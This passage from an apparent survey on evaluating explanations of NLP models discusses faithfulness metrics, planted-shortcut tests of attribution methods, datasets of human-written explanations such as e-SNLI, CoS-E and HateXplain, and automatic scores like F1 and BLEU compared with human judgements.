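One remedy is to also train models on text with missing words. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but most of its words removed at random. The resulting models lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average across six datasets, and handled missing words far better.

Explanations of these models often scored worse. On a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.36. Hase and colleagues conclude that good scores are easier to get when the altered text is unfamiliar to the model, because more words can then be found whose removal sends its confidence to an extreme. They argue that nobody should prefer the ordinary models for seeming easier to explain.

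However, the extra training produces a different model. That is acceptable for developers still building a system, but a company that wants to audit a system it already runs needs an explanation of that system. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) raises this objection to a related method that also adapts the model to altered text.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes the extra training in its definition of faithfulness. Word scores must predict the effects of a given set of changes to the input, within a stated margin, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. Even a high comprehensiveness score therefore could not establish faithfulness for a model that was never trained on text with words missing. The definition is precise, but it rules out most existing models without testing them.

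*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposed "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which mask each word with a probability based on its score instead of using a cut-off to decide which words to delete. In the soft sufficiency test, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this type of test can give one method a better sufficiency score than another simply because the model receives more of the text. Suppose one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both rank the words in the same order, but the test keeps 80% of the words on average with the first method and only 20% with the second.

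Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power α, chosen separately for each method so that all methods keep the same expected share of words, π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here *m* is the number of words and *s* their scores. They repeat the test for many values of π. In experiments with Llama and Mistral models, no method was consistently best on corrected sufficiency. A method they designed did well on corrected comprehensiveness, but a trial by researchers who designed neither the method nor the metric would be stronger evidence.

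### Planting a known reason

All these repairs still infer the model's reasons from its reaction to altered text. Bastings and colleagues instead put a reason into the model and checked whether explanation methods could find it. They took real datasets of film reviews and online comments and added 20% more examples, which they made by copying existing texts and inserting invented symbols that determined the label. They used three kinds of planted shortcut:

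- **Single symbol:** one symbol means positive and another means negative.
- **Symbol in context:** the symbol determines the label only if a further symbol is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both symbols appear, and their order determines the label.

For the two-symbol shortcuts, they also inserted single symbols into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the model could not rely on one symbol alone.

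They then had to show that the models used the shortcut. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained only on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing, so nothing else in those texts revealed the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average.

An explanation method passed if it ranked the planted symbols above all other words. The table shows the share of top-ranked places that went to planted symbols in tests on short film reviews. For the two-symbol shortcuts, 0.50 means a method found one of the two symbols on average. BERT is a language model from 2018, and the LSTM is an older type of network that processes text word by word.

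| Method | Model | Single symbol | Symbol in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient size | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

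The simplest method, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word's numerical code, was nearly perfect on BERT but found only about half of the two-symbol shortcuts on the LSTM. Integrated gradients did much better on the LSTM than on BERT.

Small technical choices also changed the results. For integrated gradients on BERT, replacing the baseline of zeros with mask symbols raised the single-symbol result from 0.29 to 0.71. A word's gradient is a vector, or list of numbers, and the table's figures use the vector's length. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the numbers instead, which let positive and negative values cancel out, BERT's result fell from 0.99 to about 0.4. This may help explain why Hase and colleagues found that simple gradients performed very badly. They summed the numbers, which ranks words in the same order as averaging.

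Success with planted shortcuts may not carry over to ordinary predictions. The results already differ between one planted symbol and two, between short and long texts, and between two kinds of network. The planted symbols are also unusually clear reasons for a prediction, because they fully determine the label. A model's prediction on a real review may depend on many weak cues, or on a pattern that highlighting cannot show well, such as overlap between two sentences. Bastings and colleagues tested only English texts with two possible labels, and trained each model once. They recommend the procedure to developers who suspect a particular shortcut, and it is well suited to that narrower purpose.

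### Metrics that rank the same methods differently

For ordinary predictions, researchers still have to choose among metrics, and the choice matters because the metrics don't always agree. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) gathered 362 publications on automatic evaluation and sorted their metrics into 41 groups.

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, show that two faithfulness metrics can disagree about which explanation method is best. They used four methods to explain one model's prediction for the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked word deletion first and LIME last, while a metric that counts how many top-ranked words must be removed before the predicted label changes ranked LIME first and word deletion last.

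Chan and colleagues decided which metrics to trust by measuring their diagnosticity, the probability that a metric gives the more faithful of two explanations the better score. Nobody knows which explanations of a real model are faithful, so they paired explanations from established methods with random word scores and assumed that the random ones were less faithful. The table shows the average results for BERT on three datasets.

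| Metric | What it checks | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | How far the probability falls without the top words | 77% |
| Sufficiency | How far it falls with only the top words | 74% |
| Monotonicity | Whether word scores track the probability as words are added | 73% |
| Flip fraction | What share of top words must go before the label changes | 68% |
| Correlation | Whether removing higher-scoring words lowers the probability more | 67% |
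| Single-word flip | Whether removing the top word changes the label | 8% |

The last metric does so badly because removing one word rarely changes the label, so the metric usually cannot distinguish the two explanations. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need only about five runs of the model per text, while monotonicity and correlation need one run for every word.

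This is useful evidence against the worst metrics but weaker support for the best, because telling LIME from random numbers is easier than telling LIME from integrated gradients, which is what researchers usually want to do. The high scores also did not recur in a later experiment. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* reports a diagnosticity of 0.39 for a rescaled version of comprehensiveness and 0.35 for sufficiency. The soft versions scored 0.53 and 0.46. If a coin toss would score 0.5, as it would under Chan and colleagues' definition, even the soft versions were close to chance. The paper also found, as Chan and colleagues had, that different metrics ranked explanation methods differently.

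*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to written explanations by editing models instead of using random scores as the unfaithful case.

Relying on a metric that favours certain words by design is also a problem because people can search for whatever it rewards. Hase and colleagues generated many random highlights for each text and kept the one with the best score. This search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. The winning highlights did preserve the model's confidence, but they won because the search used the same measure as the test. A method that optimises a metric therefore needs other evidence of faithfulness.

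### When scores from different models are not comparable

Even a perfect explanation can get a mediocre score. Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs, so the true contribution of each input is known. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Removing the inputs one at a time, from most to least important, and averaging the falls in output gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. Both explanations are exactly right, but the second scores higher because its model depends more on one input, so the output falls sooner.

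Real language models differ even more. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared such scores across models, and think those studies' conclusions may be wrong.

A proposed correction finds the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the words can produce for a given model and text, then places the actual score between those limits. A 12-word text has about 479 million orderings, so the correction uses an approximate search for longer texts. It often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within one model. On a set of news articles, the rank correlation between corrected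 and uncorrected comprehensiveness was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Uncorrected scores therefore seem reasonable for choosing a method for one model, but not for claiming that one model is easier to explain than another.

### Changing how words are removed

Basu and Chakraborty tested whether a highlight's score depends on how the words around it are removed. They kept the top 20% of words and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts in the dataset, excluding words that strongly suggested a label. They compared each highlight with 50 random highlights of the same size. A highlight's win rate is the share of these random highlights that it beat, and a win rate of 50% would be expected by chance.

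They illustrate the procedure with the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", with "gorgeous" and "seductive" highlighted. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 on the full phrase and 0.50 on an empty input. When the other words are deleted, the probability is 0.72, so the highlight preserves 0.22 of the 0.28 rise, or 79%. When they are replaced instead, the probability is 0.61, and the highlight preserves 39%. The win rate also drops from 92% to 68%, although the model and the highlight are the same.

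Basu and Chakraborty compared deleting the other words with replacing them, using seven language models and four English datasets. The largest gap came from a Llama model deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Highlights based on attention beat 86.4% of random ones when the other words were deleted, but only 42.6% when they were replaced. In five of 28 such comparisons, switching methods moved this win rate across 55%, which Basu and Chakraborty treat as the minimum for positive evidence. Deletion tended to give higher win rates on short texts, while replacement gave higher ones for most models on long film reviews.

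In 18 of 56 set-ups that used deletion, the highlights did worse than random ones on average. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations "anti-faithful" and warn that they mislead users. That is too strong for most of the 18, whose win rates of between 40% and 50% suggest that the highlights were roughly as uninformative as random ones. The result still undermines the assumption behind diagnosticity that an explanation from an established method is very likely to be more faithful than random scores.

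Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both ways of removing words and treating agreement as stronger evidence. For a Qwen model on the same sentence task, the win rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. To check whether agreement is a reliable sign, they examined highlights they considered clearly wrong, such as ones that picked "a" over "gorgeous", and others they considered clearly faithful. The two tests agreed in both groups. But a model may really rely on an odd-looking word, and nothing independently confirmed that the supposedly faithful highlights were faithful. Models with planted shortcuts would be a better check, because researchers would know which words the highlights should contain.

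## Datasets that contain human explanations

The practitioners whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted human-written explanations as a standard for judging machine-generated ones. These come from explainable datasets, in which each text has a label and at least one person's reason for it. In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 such datasets. In more than 90% of them, people wrote or marked the explanations. Most of these people were online workers paid for each small task, and the rest were experts, students or the researchers themselves.

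### Three forms and the instructions behind them

Wiegreffe and Marasović sort human explanations into highlights, free text and structured explanations. Structured explanations use ordinary language but must follow the researchers' rules. In WorldTree, a dataset of school science questions, each explanation is a set of short facts, about six on average, linked by the words they share. For other datasets, annotators (the people who supply labels and explanations) had to build sentences from phrases in the question and a few permitted connecting words.

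Researchers seldom ask annotators why a text has its label, because the question is too open. They ask narrower questions, and the wording affects the answers. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) compares two sets of instructions for annotating film reviews. One asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, and the other asked for all words that reflect the sentiment. Given "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", an annotator might mark only "entertainment" under the first instruction, but "rare", "entertainment" and "education" under the second. A model explanation that highlights all three words would then match the second dataset better than the first.

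Most instructions ask annotators to highlight enough words to justify the label, but not every word that supports it. In an example from Wiegreffe and Marasović, a reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and then refuses to waste more words on it. Those two words justify the label "negative", but the rest of the sentence is negative too. An explanation method designed to find all the evidence would also mark the refusal, and would lose points for not matching the shorter human highlight. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore advise against using incomplete human highlights to score such methods automatically.

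Highlighting doesn't work for some labels. For example, a comment is labeled "not a personal attack" because it contains no attack, so annotators have no passage to highlight as the reason.

### Four widely used datasets

| Dataset | Size | Annotators' task | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | About 569,000 sentence pairs | Highlight the essential words, then write an explanation that makes sense by itself | "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". Reason: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." |
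| CoS-E, version 1.11 | 10,962 questions | Highlight words in the question, then briefly explain the correct answer | Where is a frisbee in play likely to be? In the air. Reason: "A frisbee floats on air." |
| ECQA | The same 10,962 questions | List facts that support the correct answer and facts that rule out the others, then combine them | The frisbee question again. Reason, in summary: people throw frisbees through the air in an outdoor game; one can be in a park at any time, but lands on a roof or in a tree only after play. |
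| HateXplain | 20,148 social media posts | Label the post, name the group it targets, and highlight the words that justify the label | A post complaining that Twitter is full of young lesbians, for whom it uses a slur. Label: offensive. Target: gay people. |

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to an existing dataset of sentence pairs, which are labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Annotators saw the label before they explained it. The software rejected explanations that were shorter than three words or copied either sentence. The researchers also compared every explanation with 56 uninformative templates, such as one that merely states that the first sentence implies the second, and had annotators redo the 11% that closely matched one.

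Camburu and colleagues then graded 1,000 explanations by hand. They report an overall error rate of 9.62%, with rates of 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral pairs and 9.38% for contradictions. These figures are not quite consistent, because the three labels are about equally common and their error rates average 12%. Tan gives an example of a bad entailment explanation. The first sentence describes bikers on a stone road with spectators watching, and the second says that the bikers are on a stone road. The annotator wrote that the spectators imply a bike competition, which has nothing to do with the second sentence.

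Many e-SNLI explanations still follow set patterns, such as "X is another form of Y". Wiegreffe and Marasović don't consider this a fault in itself, since people may naturally explain such relations in a few standard ways. But the patterns reveal the label, and a network given only the explanation predicted it with 96.83% accuracy.

Wiegreffe and Marasović also cite e-SNLI as a dataset with too few annotators, because Camburu and colleagues report an average of 860 explanations from each of 6,325 people. That would make 5.4 million explanations, about nine times as many as the dataset contains. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) gives the average as 86, which is consistent with the dataset's size. The corrected figure weakens the criticism, since Wiegreffe and Marasović were concerned about datasets with one annotator for every 100 to 1,000 examples, where models can learn the habits of individual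 annotators.

CoS-E has worse problems. For this dataset, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected one explanation for each of several thousand multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and acknowledged that many explanations remained noisy after their checks. Wiegreffe and Marasović found "rivers flow trough valleys" attached to 529 questions and "health complications" to 134, including one whose answer was "printer". Another 522 explanations were just variants of the claim that the answer was the most relevant word. Together, these explanations make up about 11% of CoS-E version 1.11.

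In *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021) hired a firm with its own quality-control team to write ECQA, a new set of explanations for the questions in CoS-E. Three judges compared 100 of the new explanations with their CoS-E counterparts. They preferred ECQA's in 92% of the comparisons and CoS-E's in 0.3%, and the rest were ties. The comparison somewhat favored ECQA, because one criterion was whether the explanation ruled out the wrong answers, which CoS-E's annotators were not required to do. ECQA's explanations are also about seven times as long.

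ECQA explains why right answers are right better than why wrong answers are wrong. Judges gave full marks to 83% of the supporting facts they checked but only 67% of the opposing ones. An example in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) shows why wrong answers are hard to explain. The question is what a cat can do, given that it can't talk, and the correct answer is "meow". ECQA's explanation is that a cat can meow but can't see the king. This rules out one implausible option but ignores "sleep all day" and "shed fur", which are also true of cats. CoS-E's explanation for the same question is only that the cat is a small carnivorous mammal.

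For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected posts from Twitter and Gab, another social network. They tested 621 annotators and kept 253. Three people labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided. If the post was hateful or offensive, two or three people then highlighted the words that explained their choice, on average about five and a half out of 23. Normal posts have no highlights. The researchers tried to get the same people to label and highlight each post, but couldn't always do so.

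Agreement on the labels was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some labels may be wrong. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts where a model's prediction differed from the dataset's label, and considered 335 of them problematic. They didn't review posts where the two matched, so the overall rate of bad labels is unknown.

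### How to collect better explanations

Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend starting with a pilot study of how people explain the task. If most explanations have a common structure, researchers should build it into the instructions. Annotators also need training and a test on the task itself, because they can't explain a label they don't understand. Some tasks, such as spotting lies or predicting reoffending, may be too hard for people even after training. Ideally, the same person chooses the label and explains it. If that is impossible, researchers should at least ask the person writing the explanation whether they agree with the label.

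One suggestion for quality control is to have a second group of annotators edit what the first group produced. The evidence for editing comes mostly from other kinds of dataset. In one case, annotators who edited sentences left fewer of the accidental patterns that models exploit than annotators who wrote them from scratch. The rejected drafts are also useful as examples of bad explanations. *COPA-SSE* (2022), which contains 9,747 explanations of 1,500 commonsense questions, up to nine for each, similarly keeps the poorer ones as negative examples.

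Wiegreffe and Marasović also want researchers to publish their exact instructions and say which requirements were only for convenience. Camburu and colleagues, for instance, preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women", because the second makes no sense without the original sentences. That preference is reasonable for a dataset, but a machine explanation can refer back to the text it explains and still be correct.

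### Three uses with different requirements

Researchers use human explanations for training models to generate explanations of their predictions, for improving those predictions, and for evaluating explanations. A dataset good enough for one of these purposes may be poor for another.

Training a model to explain itself takes many clear and consistent examples, because the model also learns any faults in them. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to choose a label and then explain it. Among 80 test pairs that it labelled correctly, only 35% of the explanations were correct. A network that wrote the explanation first and based the label on it got 64% of its explanations right, but its label accuracy was lower, at 81.7% compared with 84.0%. This training teaches a model to write what a person would write but gives it no information about its own workings, so even a perfectly trained model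 might not explain itself faithfully.

Explanations improve a model's predictions only if they contain information the model can't learn from the labels. They don't have to be readable or complete. On e-SNLI, adding explanations made no difference to label accuracy. On CoS-E, training with human explanations raised accuracy from 63.8% to 65.5%. Accuracy reached 89.8% when the model also had human explanations for the test questions, but the annotators had seen the correct answers, and 58% of the explanations in that version of the dataset contain the correct answer.

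Better highlights don't reliably help either. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four small language models on human highlights from six datasets. They expected the most benefit from highlights that were enough on their own for a model to predict the label, but found no such pattern. BERT improved when the test topics differed from the training topics, but results for other models and tasks were inconsistent. However, Mathew and colleagues found that training on highlights reduced their models' bias against the groups that hateful posts target.

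Datasets used for evaluation need accuracy and variety more than size. CoS-E was good enough for Rajani and colleagues to train on, but scoring against it would penalise a sensible explanation of "printer" for not resembling "health complications". An evaluation set also needs several explanations of each item, because scoring against only one penalises every other valid reason. e-SNLI has three for each test pair but only one for each training pair. Even three don't cover all the ways of wording a reason. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that researchers who use e-SNLI for evaluation usually compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand because automatic scoring is unreliable.

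### Why human highlights are not ground truth for faithfulness

Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Wiegreffe and Marasović and Dembinsky and colleagues treat agreement with human highlights as a measure of plausibility, not faithfulness.

Comparing explanations with human highlights can favor an unfaithful explanation, as the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI show. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model that saw only the second sentence of each pair still chose the correct label 67% of the time, because certain words give the label away. "Sleeping", for example, appears mostly in contradictions. If the pair were "A man is jogging" and "A man is sleeping", a person would highlight both "jogging" and "sleeping". If the model looked only at "sleeping", a faithful explanation would highlight that word alone and match half of the human answer. An unfaithful explanation that highlighted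 both words would get a perfect score and hide the model's fault.

One defence of the comparison is that a model that predicts accurately has probably learned the intended reasons. Dembinsky and colleagues call this the central assumption behind such tests, and cite a recommendation to use only examples on which the model is correct and confident. That removes cases in which the model plainly misunderstood the text, but not the jogging example, where the model gives the right answer and may well be confident.

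Human highlights are more useful for judging the model than for judging the explanation. If another test has already shown that an explanation is faithful, a mismatch with the human highlight suggests that the model learned a shortcut. Kamp and colleagues describe human highlights as a tool for this purpose. In the jogging example, a developer who trusted the model's explanation would learn from the missing word that the model ignores the first sentence. The faithfulness test has to come first because comparing the explanation with a human highlight can't show whether the explanation is faithful.

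Tan also questions whether human explanations are accurate even about people. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain why. People misreport their own thinking. In studies of admission decisions, they used legitimate criteria to justify preferences that were based on race. Everyday explanations leave out most of the steps, and people will readily explain labels that are wrong.

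In many datasets, including e-SNLI, CoS-E and ECQA, annotators saw the correct label before writing their explanations, so the explanations justify that label rather than record how someone reached it. This matters less for a question about frisbees, where readers can check the reason themselves, than for a judgement about whether a joke is hateful. Tan accepts that people can give valid reasons on some tasks and that incomplete explanations can still be useful.

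### Different reasons for the same label

People who agree on a label often give different reasons for it. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts explanations of sentence pairs into eight types of reasoning, such as the meanings of words, logical conflict, or knowledge of social customs. A trained annotator applied these types to 1,002 pairs from e-SNLI, each with three explanations of the same label. For 61% of the pairs, the explanations included more than one type. Some of this variation arose because the researchers split an explanation in two when it gave two reasons. But splitting added only 102 explanations, so at least 51% of the pairs would still have had more than one type without it.

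People can highlight the same words for different reasons. In one example from *LiTEx*, two people both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that nobody normally wears the two together, and the other that people don't wear tank tops in Alaska. A machine explanation could match both people's highlights exactly but match only one of their reasons, or neither.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a single reference explanation is especially misleading for subjective tasks, such as detecting hate speech, where people's backgrounds and values affect what they find offensive. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement on highlights was 0.49 in HateXplain and 0.62 in HateBRXplain, a dataset of about 7,000 Portuguese comments on Brazilian politicians. Agreement may be higher in HateBRXplain partly because two experts marked its comments,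 while online workers marked HateXplain.

Researchers have to decide how to merge highlights that differ. Suppose three people read the film review from earlier. One marks "rare" and "entertainment", and the other two each mark "entertainment" and "education". A majority vote keeps "entertainment" and "education" and discards "rare". Keeping every marked word treats all three words equally. Scoring each word by the share of people who marked it gives "entertainment" 1, "education" 0.67 and "rare" 0.33, which preserves the disagreement.

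Muscato and colleagues trained models on these and other versions and concluded that the graded ones generally work better, but their results are more mixed. On the Brazilian comments, models trained on the graded versions best predicted how annotators' labels would be divided. But the model trained on the majority vote produced the highlights most like people's, whether the researchers compared exact words or rankings of words. The stronger argument for keeping individual highlights is that researchers can calculate a majority vote from them later, but can't recover the minority's reasons from a dataset that leaves them out.

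Keeping every explanation makes it harder to tell a minority opinion from a mistake. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes VariErrNLI, a dataset annotated in two rounds to separate the two. In the first round, four annotators each labelled about 500 sentence pairs, with as many labels as they thought reasonable, and wrote one sentence to justify each label, which produced 1,933 explanations in total. In the second, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label. An unusual reason that passes this check counts as a real difference of opinion. The method is thorough but expensive, which may be why the dataset is so much smaller than e-SNLI.

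### Other languages, expert subjects and other tasks

In 2021, the only explainable dataset Wiegreffe and Marasović knew of that wasn't entirely in English was SCAT, which contains about 14,000 examples for machine translation. Several newer datasets cover other languages. In *X-MuTeST* (2026), Rehman, Kasu and colleagues collected highlights for about 6,000 posts in Hindi, 4,500 in Telugu and 6,300 in English. They knew of no earlier hate speech datasets of this kind in Hindi or Telugu. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses BullySent, about 6,400 highlighted posts that mix Hindi and English. *SentiMaithili* (2025) presents the first sentiment dataset with written reasons in Maithili, an Indian language.

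A Hindi post in *X-MuTeST* shows why people who know the language need to mark the offensive words. In translation, the post invites anyone who feels offended to comment, because dogs are allowed to bark. A Hindi speaker highlighted the phrases for taking offence and barking as well as the word for dogs. GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model identified only the word for dogs as offensive. Newer models may do better, but testing them still requires a dataset with human annotations.

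Rehman and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement among their annotators, the opposite of VariErrNLI's approach. Agreement was 61–80% in the first rounds, so they gave further guidance and had everyone annotate the posts again until overall agreement reached 81–85%. This probably removed careless mistakes, but it may also have taught annotators to drop sincere differences of opinion. We can't tell from the final agreement figures how much of each happened.

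When a language has no such dataset, researchers sometimes translate an English one. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) machine-translated test examples from e-SNLI, HateXplain and a fact-checking dataset into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, and kept the original labels. This is convenient for comparing languages, but a literal translation of an English insult may not offend anyone in Bengali, and then both the label and the human highlight are wrong.

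Datasets from expert fields tend to be small. In Wiegreffe and Marasović's list, SciFact has expert evidence for 995 scientific claims, and a dataset of alleged legal violations has about 11,000 cases, compared with e-SNLI's 569,000 pairs. Ordinary online workers can't easily supply the missing explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that an explanation full of medical terms may convince a lay reader while a doctor sees that the reasoning is wrong. The same problem affects anyone who writes or checks reference explanations.

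The new human-made datasets from *X-MuTeST* and *SentiMaithili* are for classification, but older ones cover other tasks. Besides translation, the 2021 review covers many datasets for answering questions about a passage, including HotpotQA, in which people marked the supporting sentences. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) has a broader recent collection of more than 200,000 explanations in Chinese, written by language models, for tasks that include reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to.

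### Explanations written by language models

Researchers use language models to generate explanations because human explanations are slow and expensive to collect. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that human explanations don't always improve a model's performance and can harm it. For training, the source of an explanation may therefore matter less than whether it improves performance. Similarly, Rajani and colleagues found in 2019 that giving a model another model's explanations during both training and testing raised its accuracy on commonsense questions to 72.6%.

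Machine-written explanations can replace human ones in evaluation only if they resemble what people would say. *LiTEx* tested this by having GPT-4o and two other models write several explanations for each sentence pair. Having GPT-4o predict which words a person would highlight barely changed its similarity to human explanations, which was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Describing the eight types of reasoning to it raised the score to 0.61. However, the experiment compared each machine explanation only with the closest human one, so a model could score well by repeating one reason, without covering the variety that makes multiple explanations worth collecting.

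Evaluating a model's explanations against machine-written ones is riskier. If two language models explain a label the same way, they may have learned the same patterns from similar training data. In the Hindi example, explanations that marked only "dogs" would have agreed with one another but missed most of what a Hindi speaker found offensive.

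## Scoring machine explanations against human ones

Once researchers have a dataset of human explanations, they can automatically score a machine's explanation by how closely it matches the human one. This score is a proxy for the explanation's value to people. Proxy scores are easy to compute and repeatable, and developers can use them to rank their systems on public leaderboards. But the scores are useful only if people find the explanations from higher-scoring systems better.

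### Counting shared sentences

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected about 113,000 questions that take more than one Wikipedia article to answer. Online workers read paragraphs from two articles, wrote a question that required both, and marked the sentences that determine the answer. In the version used by the leaderboard study below, a system receives those two paragraphs mixed with eight others. It must return an answer and its own list of supporting sentences, which serves as its explanation.

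One question asks for the area of the desert surrounding the town of Ghanzi. The human explanation has two sentences, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari Desert and the other giving the desert's area as 900,000 km². Schuff and colleagues show a real system that answered correctly but whose explanation left out the second sentence and paired the first with an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi.

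Precision is the share of the system's sentences that are in the human explanation, here one of two. Recall is the share of the human sentences that the system found, also one of two. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 + 0.5} = 0.5$$

For highlights, the calculation is the same but counts words instead of sentences.

The system would also have scored 0.5 if it had found the sentence about the desert's area and missed the one about the town. Its actual explanation omits the figure readers want to check, while this alternative would include the figure but leave them to trust that Ghanzi is in the Kalahari. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2020) criticised this weak link between answers and explanations. It proposed a score called LocA, which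 is high when the answer appears inside the explanation and would be zero for the real system's output.

The HotpotQA leaderboard ranks systems by joint-F1. This score multiplies the answer's precision by the explanation's precision, does the same for recall, and combines the two products as above. The Kalahari output's answer is fully correct, so its joint-F1 equals its explanation's F1, which is 0.5. If the answer had shared no words with the correct one, joint-F1 would be zero, no matter how good the explanation was.

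### Comparing free text

Two good written explanations can share few words. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, counts the words and short word sequences in the machine's text that also occur in the human text. One e-SNLI pair describes a man leaning over a pickup truck, and the human explanation is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." Inserting "not" before "touching" makes the explanation wrong, but 12 of its 13 words and 10 of its 12 two-word sequences still match. "Leaning on something requires contact" is a good explanation but shares no words with the human one.

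Newer scores are designed to compare meanings. BERTScore matches words by numerical representations of their meaning in context, so "contact" can count as similar to "touching". BLEURT is a language model trained to predict how people would judge a text against a reference. Both can recognise a paraphrase, but they can still give a low score to a valid explanation that offers a different reason from the reference. *e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that answers "Yes" when asked whether a girl in a picture is happy. One correct explanation might be that she is smiling broadly and another that her team has scored, but these mean different things.

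The scores also depend on the quality of the human text. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Raffel and colleagues (2020) used BLEU on CoS-E even though they considered many of its human explanations poor or nonsensical. Automatic scores can be inaccurate even when the references are good. In *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, Jansen and colleagues (2021) compared automatic scores with expert judgements of explanations for science exam questions. The automatic scores underestimated performance by up to 36%, and by much more for some models than for others, so the error can also change how models rank.

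### Fifteen systems and 75 readers

Schuff and colleagues tested whether the HotpotQA scores agree with people's opinions. They got permission to use 24 systems from the leaderboard and chose ten, most ranked between 3rd and 65th. They added five artificial systems, which combined correct or random answers with correct sentences, random sentences, or every sentence in all ten articles.

The researchers recruited 75 online workers in the United States and assigned five to each system. Each worker judged only one system's output, on 25 questions drawn from a pool of 100. For every question, they rated whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide if it was correct (utility), and whether it helped them understand how the system reached it (consistency). The researchers also timed the workers. At the end, they rated the system's usability and the mental effort it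 required.

The table shows six of the 15 systems. FE2H on ALBERT was the highest-ranked real system in the study, and IRC was ranked 63rd.

| System | Joint-F1 | Usability (0–100) | Utility (1–7) | Consistency (1–7) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, correct sentences | 1.00 | 83.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 41 |
| FE2H on ALBERT | 0.77 | 97.5 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 82 |
| IRC | 0.59 | 83.3 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 118 |
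| Correct answers, all sentences | 0.12 | 85.8 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 75 |
| Random answers, correct sentences | 0.02 | 20.8 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 44 |
| Correct answers, random sentences | 0.00 | 15.8 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 44 |

The system with random answers and correct sentences scored near zero on Joint-F1, but people rated its explanations 5.4 out of 7 for utility, presumably because the sentences revealed that the answers were wrong. The same explanations got only 2.1 for consistency because they didn't show where the answers came from, and a single score can't express both results.

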